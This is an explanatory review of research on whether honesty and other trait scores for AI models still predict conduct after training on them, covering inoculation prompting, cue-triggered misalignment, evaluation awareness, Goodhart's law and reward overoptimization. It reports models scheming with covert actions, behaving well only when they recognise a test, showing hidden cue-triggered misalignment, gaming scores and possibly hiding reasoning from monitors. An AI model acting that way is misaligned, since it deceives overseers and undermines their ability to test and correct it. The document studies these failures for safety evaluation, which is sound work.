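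Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with a fixed but arbitrary prompt can keep a trait from appearing where that prompt is absent, even if the prompt doesn't mention the trait. Ordinary inoculation prompts can also weaken the trait the developer wants to keep. When they reworded the prompt from one example to the next, the wanted trait came back, but so did more of the unwanted one. The size of an arbitrary prompt's effect seems to depend on the setting, because unrelated instructions did much less than relevant ones in Wichers and colleagues' programming experiment.

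This seems to contradict the earlier result, where the sentence "I always put my final answer in a box" made a habit spread from mathematics to gift ideas. The sentence's position may explain the difference. De la Fuente and Conmy put it in the model's own reply, so training taught the model to describe itself that way. An inoculation prompt puts the description in the input, where it accounts for the behaviour and leaves the model less to learn. This could be tested by training two copies of a model with the same sentence about honesty, placed in the prompt for one and in the reply for the other.

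Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They worked with six pairs of a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as French with capital letters, or historical context with dangerous sports advice. Most training examples showed both traits, and 5% showed only the wanted one. They repeated that 5% until it made up a quarter of the training data and paired it with many different prompts, none of which asked for the unwanted trait. The remaining examples kept the inoculation prompt. On average, the resulting models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one than models trained with the inoculation prompt on every example.

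The repeated examples worked only when they showed the wanted trait. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced them with replies in neither French nor capitals, the model used French about as often as before training. For honesty training, this suggests that a prompt such as "You are always honest" does less harm if a good share of the honest replies come with a different prompt or no prompt.

### A clean test and a hidden cue

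A model may also pass a standard test but still show its old behaviour when a prompt contains a cue missing from the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for this in models that developers would think they had repaired or protected. They asked open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", both plainly and with a cue that resembled the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

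| Training | Plain questions | Cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | The sea or fishing | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% good chat replies | below 0.4% | Answer as a Python string | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 good chat replies | about 0.1% or less | Answer as a Python string | 0.41% |
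| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | near 0% | A note about preparing a class | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies the earlier finding that a request for insecure code prevents emergent misalignment. With the request, GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers, but only to prompts that resembled the request. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect, with 0.3% misaligned answers under the class prompt.

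Some of the cues that bring out trained behavior would be hard to guess. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt also gave misaligned answers under benign prompts, such as instructions to be direct and honest or to seek the truth. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model. A developer who began an honesty test with an instruction to be honest could therefore get worse answers from such a model than its customers would.

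Dubiński and colleagues deliberately made these models with small datasets chosen to cause harm, and the rates of misconduct with a cue are often low. All three protective methods reduced misconduct overall, and long training on good chat examples nearly removed it even with the cue. Training a model on replies it had written itself, which is closer to how developers run reinforcement learning, also helped. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false trivia answers it had written itself, the exact inoculation prompt led to misaligned replies 11.6% of the time, against 21.6% when another model had written the answers. Still, good behavior on plain questions was poor evidence of how a model would behave in any setting that resembled the training data.

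### When the cue is the test itself

Tests also have recognisable features, which may include an implausibly convenient opportunity to cheat or a company described only in three neat emails. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is probably being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Needham and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 after finding that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use.

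In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied training against scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it hides from the people in charge of it. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. On tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

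The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test of their alignment. The researchers found causal evidence that awareness of a test lowers the rate of covert actions and that unawareness raises it, so they couldn't exclude that awareness explained part of the fall in covert actions. This awareness can also grow when nobody trains for it. In a separate training run that focused on capabilities, the share of cases in which the model voiced it rose from 2% to 20.6%.

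A short formula shows how awareness can distort a measured rate. Let p be the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, a its rate of covert actions in those cases, and b its rate in the rest:

measured rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a model shows a behaviour 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 60% of tests, the rate measured in testing is 4.6%. If further training only makes it better at spotting tests, so that it recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. But if the model mistakes 10% of ordinary use for a test both before and after that training, its rate in ordinary use stays at 9.1%.

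The formula also limits how much awareness could explain in the Apollo study. If recognising a test never makes covert actions more likely, the original o3 had a rate of at least 13% in the cases it did not recognise. If training had left that rate unchanged, the trained model could have reached 0.4% only by recognising about 97% of the tests or more. That is possible but seems unlikely, so training probably also changed what the model does in cases it does not recognise. The size of that change matters most for ordinary use, but it is uncertain.

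### Later measurements

Researchers have since found evaluation awareness in models from several developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI discuss it in documents they published about their models in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a case from Anthropic in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

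*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic also tried to reduce evaluation awareness directly, by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning that it was being evaluated. In scenarios that offered a tempting chance to misbehave, the steered model was in some cases more likely to take a misaligned action. The paper reports very few mentions of evaluation in its own tests, but treats such counts as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

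*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that can recognize an evaluation without saying so. The model was trained to produce a marker in its output more often when the prompt suggests an evaluation. Telling it in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test deployed models. Steering the activations worked less well than prompting. If the same holds for other models, testers who just add "you are deployed" to a scenario, or who steer against awareness, may remove only part of that awareness and misjudge how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

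### Why a test of actions is still a test

These results differ from those on transparent questionnaires, where a model that ticks "strongly agree" beside a statement about honesty has only described itself. A model that declines to falsify a report in a simulated office has acted honestly, at least in that setting. Researchers have good reason to prefer this second kind of evidence, but the model may still recognise the simulated office as a test.

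The subtraction that separated a changed disposition from test-specific responding is less reliable if the model behaves better on work samples because they look like a test. In the earlier example, the honesty score rose by 2 points and conduct by 0.5, which left 1.5 points as test-specific. If 0.3 points of the gain in conduct appeared only because the work samples looked like a test, then the disposition improved by 0.2 points and the test-specific part was 1.8.

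A model may behave differently in tests and in ordinary use because of adversarial Goodhart, with the model itself manipulating the measure rather than a company that wants a good score. If a model had aims that its developer would remove, and could infer that a bad result leads to more training, behaving well during tests would serve those aims. Test results would then be least reliable as a guide to ordinary behaviour for the models that testers most need to catch.

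The same gap can arise even if the model has no aims. If most examples of good behaviour in training look like tests, the model may learn to behave well when things look like a test, much as Zhao and colleagues' models learned to mention goblins under one prompt. Test results alone aren't enough to distinguish this model from one that behaves well in order to pass. More varied training examples should help with the first model but wouldn't help much with the second, because it would also behave well in the new settings whenever it recognised them.

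However, a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would otherwise. If a and b are equal in the formula, the measured rate is accurate no matter how many tests the model recognises. The rise from 2% to 20.6% and the frequency of remarks about being tested both concern only p. To learn whether a score is inflated, researchers have to vary whether the model classifies its situation as a test and see whether its behaviour changes. The Apollo study and Anthropic both did this and found a difference, though Anthropic found one only in some cases.

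Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates the belief that a test is checking for refusal from the belief that it is measuring ability, and reports that the belief about ability predicts compliance. For 52 adversarial prompts, the researchers took a piece of reasoning that didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence with a short remark about one kind of test or another, and let the model continue 50 times. A model that mistakes a harmful request for an exam question might answer it, and the test would then make the model look worse than it is in use.

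They also tried the reverse, removing the model's awareness of being tested from its reasoning. With Qwen 3 32B this gave no interpretable result, because the model wrote the idea back in. So a tester can know that a model recognised the test and still have no clean way to find out what it would have done if it hadn't.

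## Does the score still predict conduct after it has been trained on?

Training can improve every model's conduct and still make the scores a poor guide to which models are more honest, as the earlier example of ten developers suggested. It can also leave conduct unchanged and the ranking of models intact. How much predictive value a score loses depends on how the gains differ between models.

### The arithmetic of validity

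In the simple equations used so far, S = D + R and C = D, so conduct depends only on the disposition. Suppose that D and R are unrelated across models, meaning that an honest model is no more likely than any other to have a knack for honesty tests. The variance of the scores, which measures how much they differ between models, is then Var(D) + Var(R). Only the differences in D show in conduct, so the correlation between score and conduct is

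√( Var(D) / (Var(D) + Var(R)) )

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses an equivalent formula for any measure that equals a goal plus a discrepancy unrelated to it.

Suppose D has a variance of 1 and R a variance of 0.25 before anyone trains on the test. The correlation is then √(1/1.25), or 0.89. The table shows the effects of different ways of training on the test, assuming the gains are unrelated to where each model started. The last column gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two models is also the more honest one, assuming normal distributions.

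| What training adds | Var(D) | Var(R) | Correlation | Higher scorer is more honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 85% |
| The same 2 points of test-specific responding in every model | 1 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 85% |
| Test-specific gains that differ between models (variance 4) | 1 | 4.25 | 0.44 | 64% |
| Gains in disposition that differ between models (variance 4) | 5 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 93% |

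These figures don't depend on the average gain. If every model in the third row also became one point more honest, all their users would be better off, but the correlation would still be 0.44. In the last row, the gains could average zero, with half of the models becoming less honest, and the test would still be better than before at identifying those models.

If every model makes the same test-specific gain, the ranking stays the same but every score is too high. After a gain of two points, a score of 4.4 means what 2.4 used to mean. That matters to a hospital that buys only models scoring above 4, and to anyone comparing a new model with an older one that never trained on the test. In practice, gains are unlikely to be equal, because developers put different amounts of effort into any given test.

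*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a formal model of how tests of AI systems wear out, also separates systematic bias in the scores from loss of precision, and counts optimising for the test as bias. By the arithmetic above, bias that differs from model to model makes the ranking less accurate, just as random noise does.

A one-point difference in score also predicts a smaller difference in honesty after uneven test-specific training. Under the same assumptions, a model that scores one point above average is more honest than average by Var(D) / (Var(D) + Var(R)) points, which is the square of the correlation. This is 0.80 points before training and 0.19 in the third row.

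D and R may well be related, though. If a model starts out less honest and training doesn't change that, it will need more test-specific gain to reach the developer's target score. Suppose D and R both have a variance of 1 after training. If they are unrelated, the correlation between score and conduct is 0.71. If their covariance is −0.8, so that less honest models tend to have much more test-specific responding, the correlation is 0.32. If every developer stops at exactly the same score, the score can't predict differences in conduct at all.

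### Comparing only the top scorers

Buyers mostly look at models near the top of a ranking, where the correlation between score and conduct is lower even if nobody has trained on the test. With an overall correlation of 0.89 and bell-shaped distributions, the correlation among the top tenth of models is about 0.64. Those models are still about 1.6 standard deviations more honest than average, so the score is useful for finding honest models but less useful for ranking them against each other.

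Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, describe an extreme case they call "benign". Among higher and higher values of the measure, its correlation with the goal falls to zero, but the goal keeps rising. They prove that this happens when the goal and the discrepancy between it and the measure are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, even if the two are related.

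The outcome is worse if the discrepancy between measure and goal has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. The highest scores then come mostly from enormous discrepancies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top values. They roughly estimate that a measure with an overall correlation of 0.9 can become counterproductive if one selects more narrowly than about the top half.

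Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large discrepancies between the measure and the goal tend to occur where the goal is low, so the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises. An honesty test would resemble this case if the least honest models were also the best at sounding honest.

A questionnaire scored from 1 to 5 can't produce an enormous discrepancy, so scores pile up near 5 instead. Heavy tails are a more realistic worry with a judge's reward, which often has no upper limit. All of these results treat optimisation as selection among existing cases, which leaves out causal Goodhart, so they probably understate the danger of training on a trait score.

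### How a reward and its goal separated during training

The classic experiment on this question is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models far weaker than today's. It studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for the human raters, and its scores were called the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 comparisons labelled by this model to train other reward models, called proxies. Most of the proxies were much smaller, with as few as 3 million weights.

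Then they optimised language models against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. With both methods, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell.

To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the language model's replies from where they started. Their distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling the gold reward followed

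gold reward = d (α − βd)

where α sets how fast the reward rises at first and β how fast the benefit wears off. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d is 2, and by d = 4 the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the d inside the brackets. The best-of-n formula, which they had chosen from data for n up to 1,000, also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

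Larger proxies and more training data led to a higher gold reward. A larger language model exploited the proxy no more than a smaller one did. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early.

Early in such a run, the score and the goal rise together, which would reassure a developer. Whether conduct follows the score therefore depends on when the developer checks, and a good result at a modest score doesn't justify training for a higher one.

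Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate causal Goodhart. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are both longer and better, the proxy may learn to reward length. Optimising against it then produces longer answers that aren't any better. Overlong answers were a problem in other experiments the team ran. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to slow the rise in the gold reward but not reverse it. They mostly attribute the reversal to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation pushed the replies outside the range the proxy had learned from.

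The gold reward was the output of a model, so the experiment does not measure any gap between what that model rewards and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose.

Later theory has made the penalty for moving away look like a weaker safeguard. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise a 2024 proof that if the rewards have heavy tails, there is always some model with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low true reward and only a small penalty. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a model.

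### A tutor that scored better and taught worse

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, asked the same question about teaching. They measured how well an AI tutor adapts to a learner. The tutor reads a short description of the learner and plans five activities. For each activity it makes five choices, such as how much guidance to give, with four options each. Tables based on theories of learning rate how well each option suits the learner, from −1 to +1, and the tutor's score is the average over all 25 choices.

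The researchers scored Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 2,000 invented learners. Gemini's weights are closed, so they fine-tuned the open model Qwen 3 32B as a stand-in, using 589 cases in which every choice was the highest-scoring option. They then compared the two models' plans for the 30 learners on whom Gemini scored lowest. The average score rose from 0.05 with Gemini to 0.42 with the fine-tuned model, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know that any plans had changed, fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans hardly moved (4.39 and 4.51).

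The score rates each activity separately and doesn't account for what the learner has learned from earlier ones, so a plan that repeats the best activity five times gets the highest possible score. The fine-tuned model produced such a plan for every learner, including 200 who were not in its training data. It also gave all 200 the same kind of cognitive task, repeated practice. The part of the score that covers this choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall average rose because the other four parts improved.

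The researchers tried to fix the problem by rescoring the plans on the assumption that the learner progresses from one activity to the next, but the fine-tuned plans' advantage only shrank from 0.37 to 0.07 and didn't become a disadvantage.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity". Their study is strong evidence that raising a plausible score can make the work worse, but weaker evidence that the score was valid to begin with. They derived it from established theories, but even before fine-tuning it had no detectable relation to the educators' ratings (a correlation of −0.15), and the educators liked Gemini's lowest-scoring plans as much as its highest-scoring ones. Since 90% of those ratings were 4 or 5, there was little variation for any measure to predict. So the study doesn't show that the score predicted quality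 before training and stopped afterward.

The size of the fall in ratings is uncertain too. The fine-tuned model copied nearly all its explanations word for word from 100 stock phrases in the training data, and the educators may have disliked those phrases. Nearly all complaints about repetition were about the fine-tuned plans. The fine-tuned plans that drew this complaint had an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 for the other fine-tuned plans. No educator rated the stand-in model before its fine-tuning, although it was almost identical to Gemini on the researchers' automatic measures.

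Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend publishing what a perfect score looks like, which is easy for a personality questionnaire. The same short list of numbers earns every model a perfect agreeableness score, and a model can learn to write that list without becoming more agreeable. It is much harder to write a template that earns a perfect score from a judge who reads a thousand varied conversations.

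### A diagnostic that stopped discriminating

A measure can also become unreliable when nobody trains on it. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 8B on legal questions, with a deliberately shallow reward for citations, legal jargon and length, but not correctness. On 320 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the share of replies with an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

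The model may have learned to avoid answering, or the 256-token limit may have cut off its replies before they reached the answer. The reward favored replies longer than the limit allowed, and the instructions put the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell which explanation is right, and they ran the training only once.

They had prepared a diagnostic for this sort of failure, a score from 0 to 1 for how much a reply looks like legal writing, regardless of whether it is right. The average score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 after training. In a smaller sample of 84 questions, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training, and nearly all were close to the maximum afterwards. Scores this similar can't separate good replies from bad ones, and almost all the replies in this sample were now wrong.

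The diagnostic failed because it depended mostly on length, which the reward also favoured. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic has to be "structurally independent" of the reward it monitors. Independence isn't sufficient, however. They also checked whether the model's citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names they extracted after training passed, although five were the same "Boxx v. Long", which looks like a memorised pattern.

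The early checkpoints resemble Gao and colleagues' result. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on the 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. Three checkpoints are too few to fit a curve.

### Checking a trained score

These results suggest how a developer could test whether a trait score still predicts conduct after training. The most informative measure is how much conduct changes per point of score, tracked across several checkpoints. The table extends the earlier invented example, in which training raised an honesty score from 2.4 to 4.4 and the conduct rating from 2.0 to 2.5.

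| Checkpoint | Honesty score | Conduct rating | Conduct gained per point of score since the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.4 | 2.0 | |
| One third through | 3.0 | 2.45 | 0.75 |
| Two thirds through | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.19 |
| End | 4.4 | 2.5 | −0.17 |

Over the whole run, conduct improved by 0.25 for each point the score rose. A developer who tested only at the start and the end would see a modest improvement and miss that the model behaved better two thirds of the way through than at the end. The ratio is unreliable when the score has hardly moved, because a small error in the conduct rating then changes it a lot. If conduct and score are on different scales, the ratio can't show what share of the gain is real, but it can still show that the share is shrinking.

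Developers have to keep the conduct tasks, and tasks that closely resemble them, out of training. The conduct tasks can then show whether the gain extends to the kinds of work they sample, but not how the model behaves in other kinds of work, and the model may recognise them as tests. They also become less informative with repeated use. A developer who tries 50 training recipes and keeps the one with the best result on the conduct tasks is optimising for those tasks, even though no model trains on them.

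Conduct ratings are noisy, which lowers every correlation calculated from them. If half of the variation in the ratings between models is noise, a true correlation of 0.89 will appear to be about 0.63. Contreras estimated this noise by randomly splitting each model's human ratings, typically 37 of them, into two halves and checking how well the halves agreed across models. Anyone who compares validity before and after training should do this both times, because a change in the quality of the ratings could otherwise look like a change in the score's validity.

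Reworded questions test how far the gain depends on familiar wording. If the score rises by 2 points on the original questions and by 0.5 on reworded ones that are about as hard, most of the gain came from learning the wording. Song and colleagues used rewritten questionnaires to make this kind of comparison for instruction tuning. An equal gain on both sets is less conclusive, for the same reason that secret questions in a familiar style are. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model may refuse a harmful request in one form and comply after a small change, so it's worth rewording the conduct tasks too.

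A tester can check how easily the trained change gives way by instructing the model to act against it. For example, the tester can tell both the trained and untrained models to say whatever closes the sale, then compare them. Without the untrained model, the tester can't tell how much of the result is due to the instruction, a problem that affected some of Liu and colleagues' results. If the trained model is still more honest, the change is at least robust. If the difference disappears, the trained model may still be more honest by default, since a model that follows instructions closely can drop an honest manner when told to. A habit specific to the test could also survive the instruction, so this check is more useful on conduct tasks than on a questionnaire.

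Checking the score against a second instrument helps only to the extent that the two would fail for different reasons. Two questionnaires that ask a model to describe itself don't meet this condition well, because a habit of flattering self-description would raise both scores. A better pair is a questionnaire and a count of false statements in sales conversations. If the questionnaire score rises during training and the count doesn't fall, something is wrong with at least one of them, though the disagreement doesn't show which.

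*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how to do this across a whole field, using tests of ability. It estimates models' capabilities from nine tests that developers optimise for and from ten that they don't, then checks whether the first estimates are substantially higher. To put the estimates on a common scale, the method includes one test in both sets, and repeats the comparison with a different shared test each time. The tests that developers don't optimise for tend to be newer and harder, which complicates the comparison. To copy the design for honesty, researchers would need to know which honesty tests developers train on, and developers don't always disclose this.

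These checks on a single model don't show whether the score still ranks models correctly. Testing that requires conduct ratings for many models that different developers have trained in different ways. With 25 models, as in Contreras's study, a measured correlation of 0.44 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.71. That correlation would be hard to distinguish from no relationship, but clearly below the 0.89 in the first row of the validity table.

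Checking whether a trained score still predicts conduct also requires the right statistical test. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied two standard tests of validity to the same set of economic benchmarks for AI models. A structural test asks whether scores on the benchmarks vary together as a distinct group. A predictive test asks whether allowing for several distinct abilities predicts a left-out economic score better than a single general index does. The two tests gave opposite results. Training on a questionnaire could easily make answers to its items more consistent with each other, as instruction tuning did in Song and colleagues' comparison, so the questionnaire might pass a structural test while predicting conduct worse than before.

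### Keeping a measure out of the reward

The simplest way to keep a measure informative is never to use it as a reward. OpenAI recommends this for a model's chain of thought, which people and automated monitors read for signs of cheating or hidden aims. If the reward depended on the chain of thought, training could teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning and cheat anyway, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting cheating.

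On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence developers should gather before continuing large reinforcement learning runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, and developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set limits beyond which training may not continue.

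Developers can break this rule by accident, as OpenAI did when graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI analyzed whether this had made the reasoning harder to monitor. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with the analysis and welcomes the evidence that monitoring hadn't become harder. A limited lapse may therefore do little harm, but the review doesn't show how much grading would make the measure unreliable.

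Hiding the reasoning from graders may also protect it only partly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers alone could still change the model's written reasoning. A developer therefore has to keep checking that the reasoning still works as a measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checking, during training and before release, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

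The same rule would apply to honesty if a developer rewarded candid replies to real requests and kept one instrument, built on different principles, only for checking. The developer couldn't then use that instrument to correct the faults it reveals, because once its ratings became part of the reward, the developer would need another instrument to check whether the correction worked.
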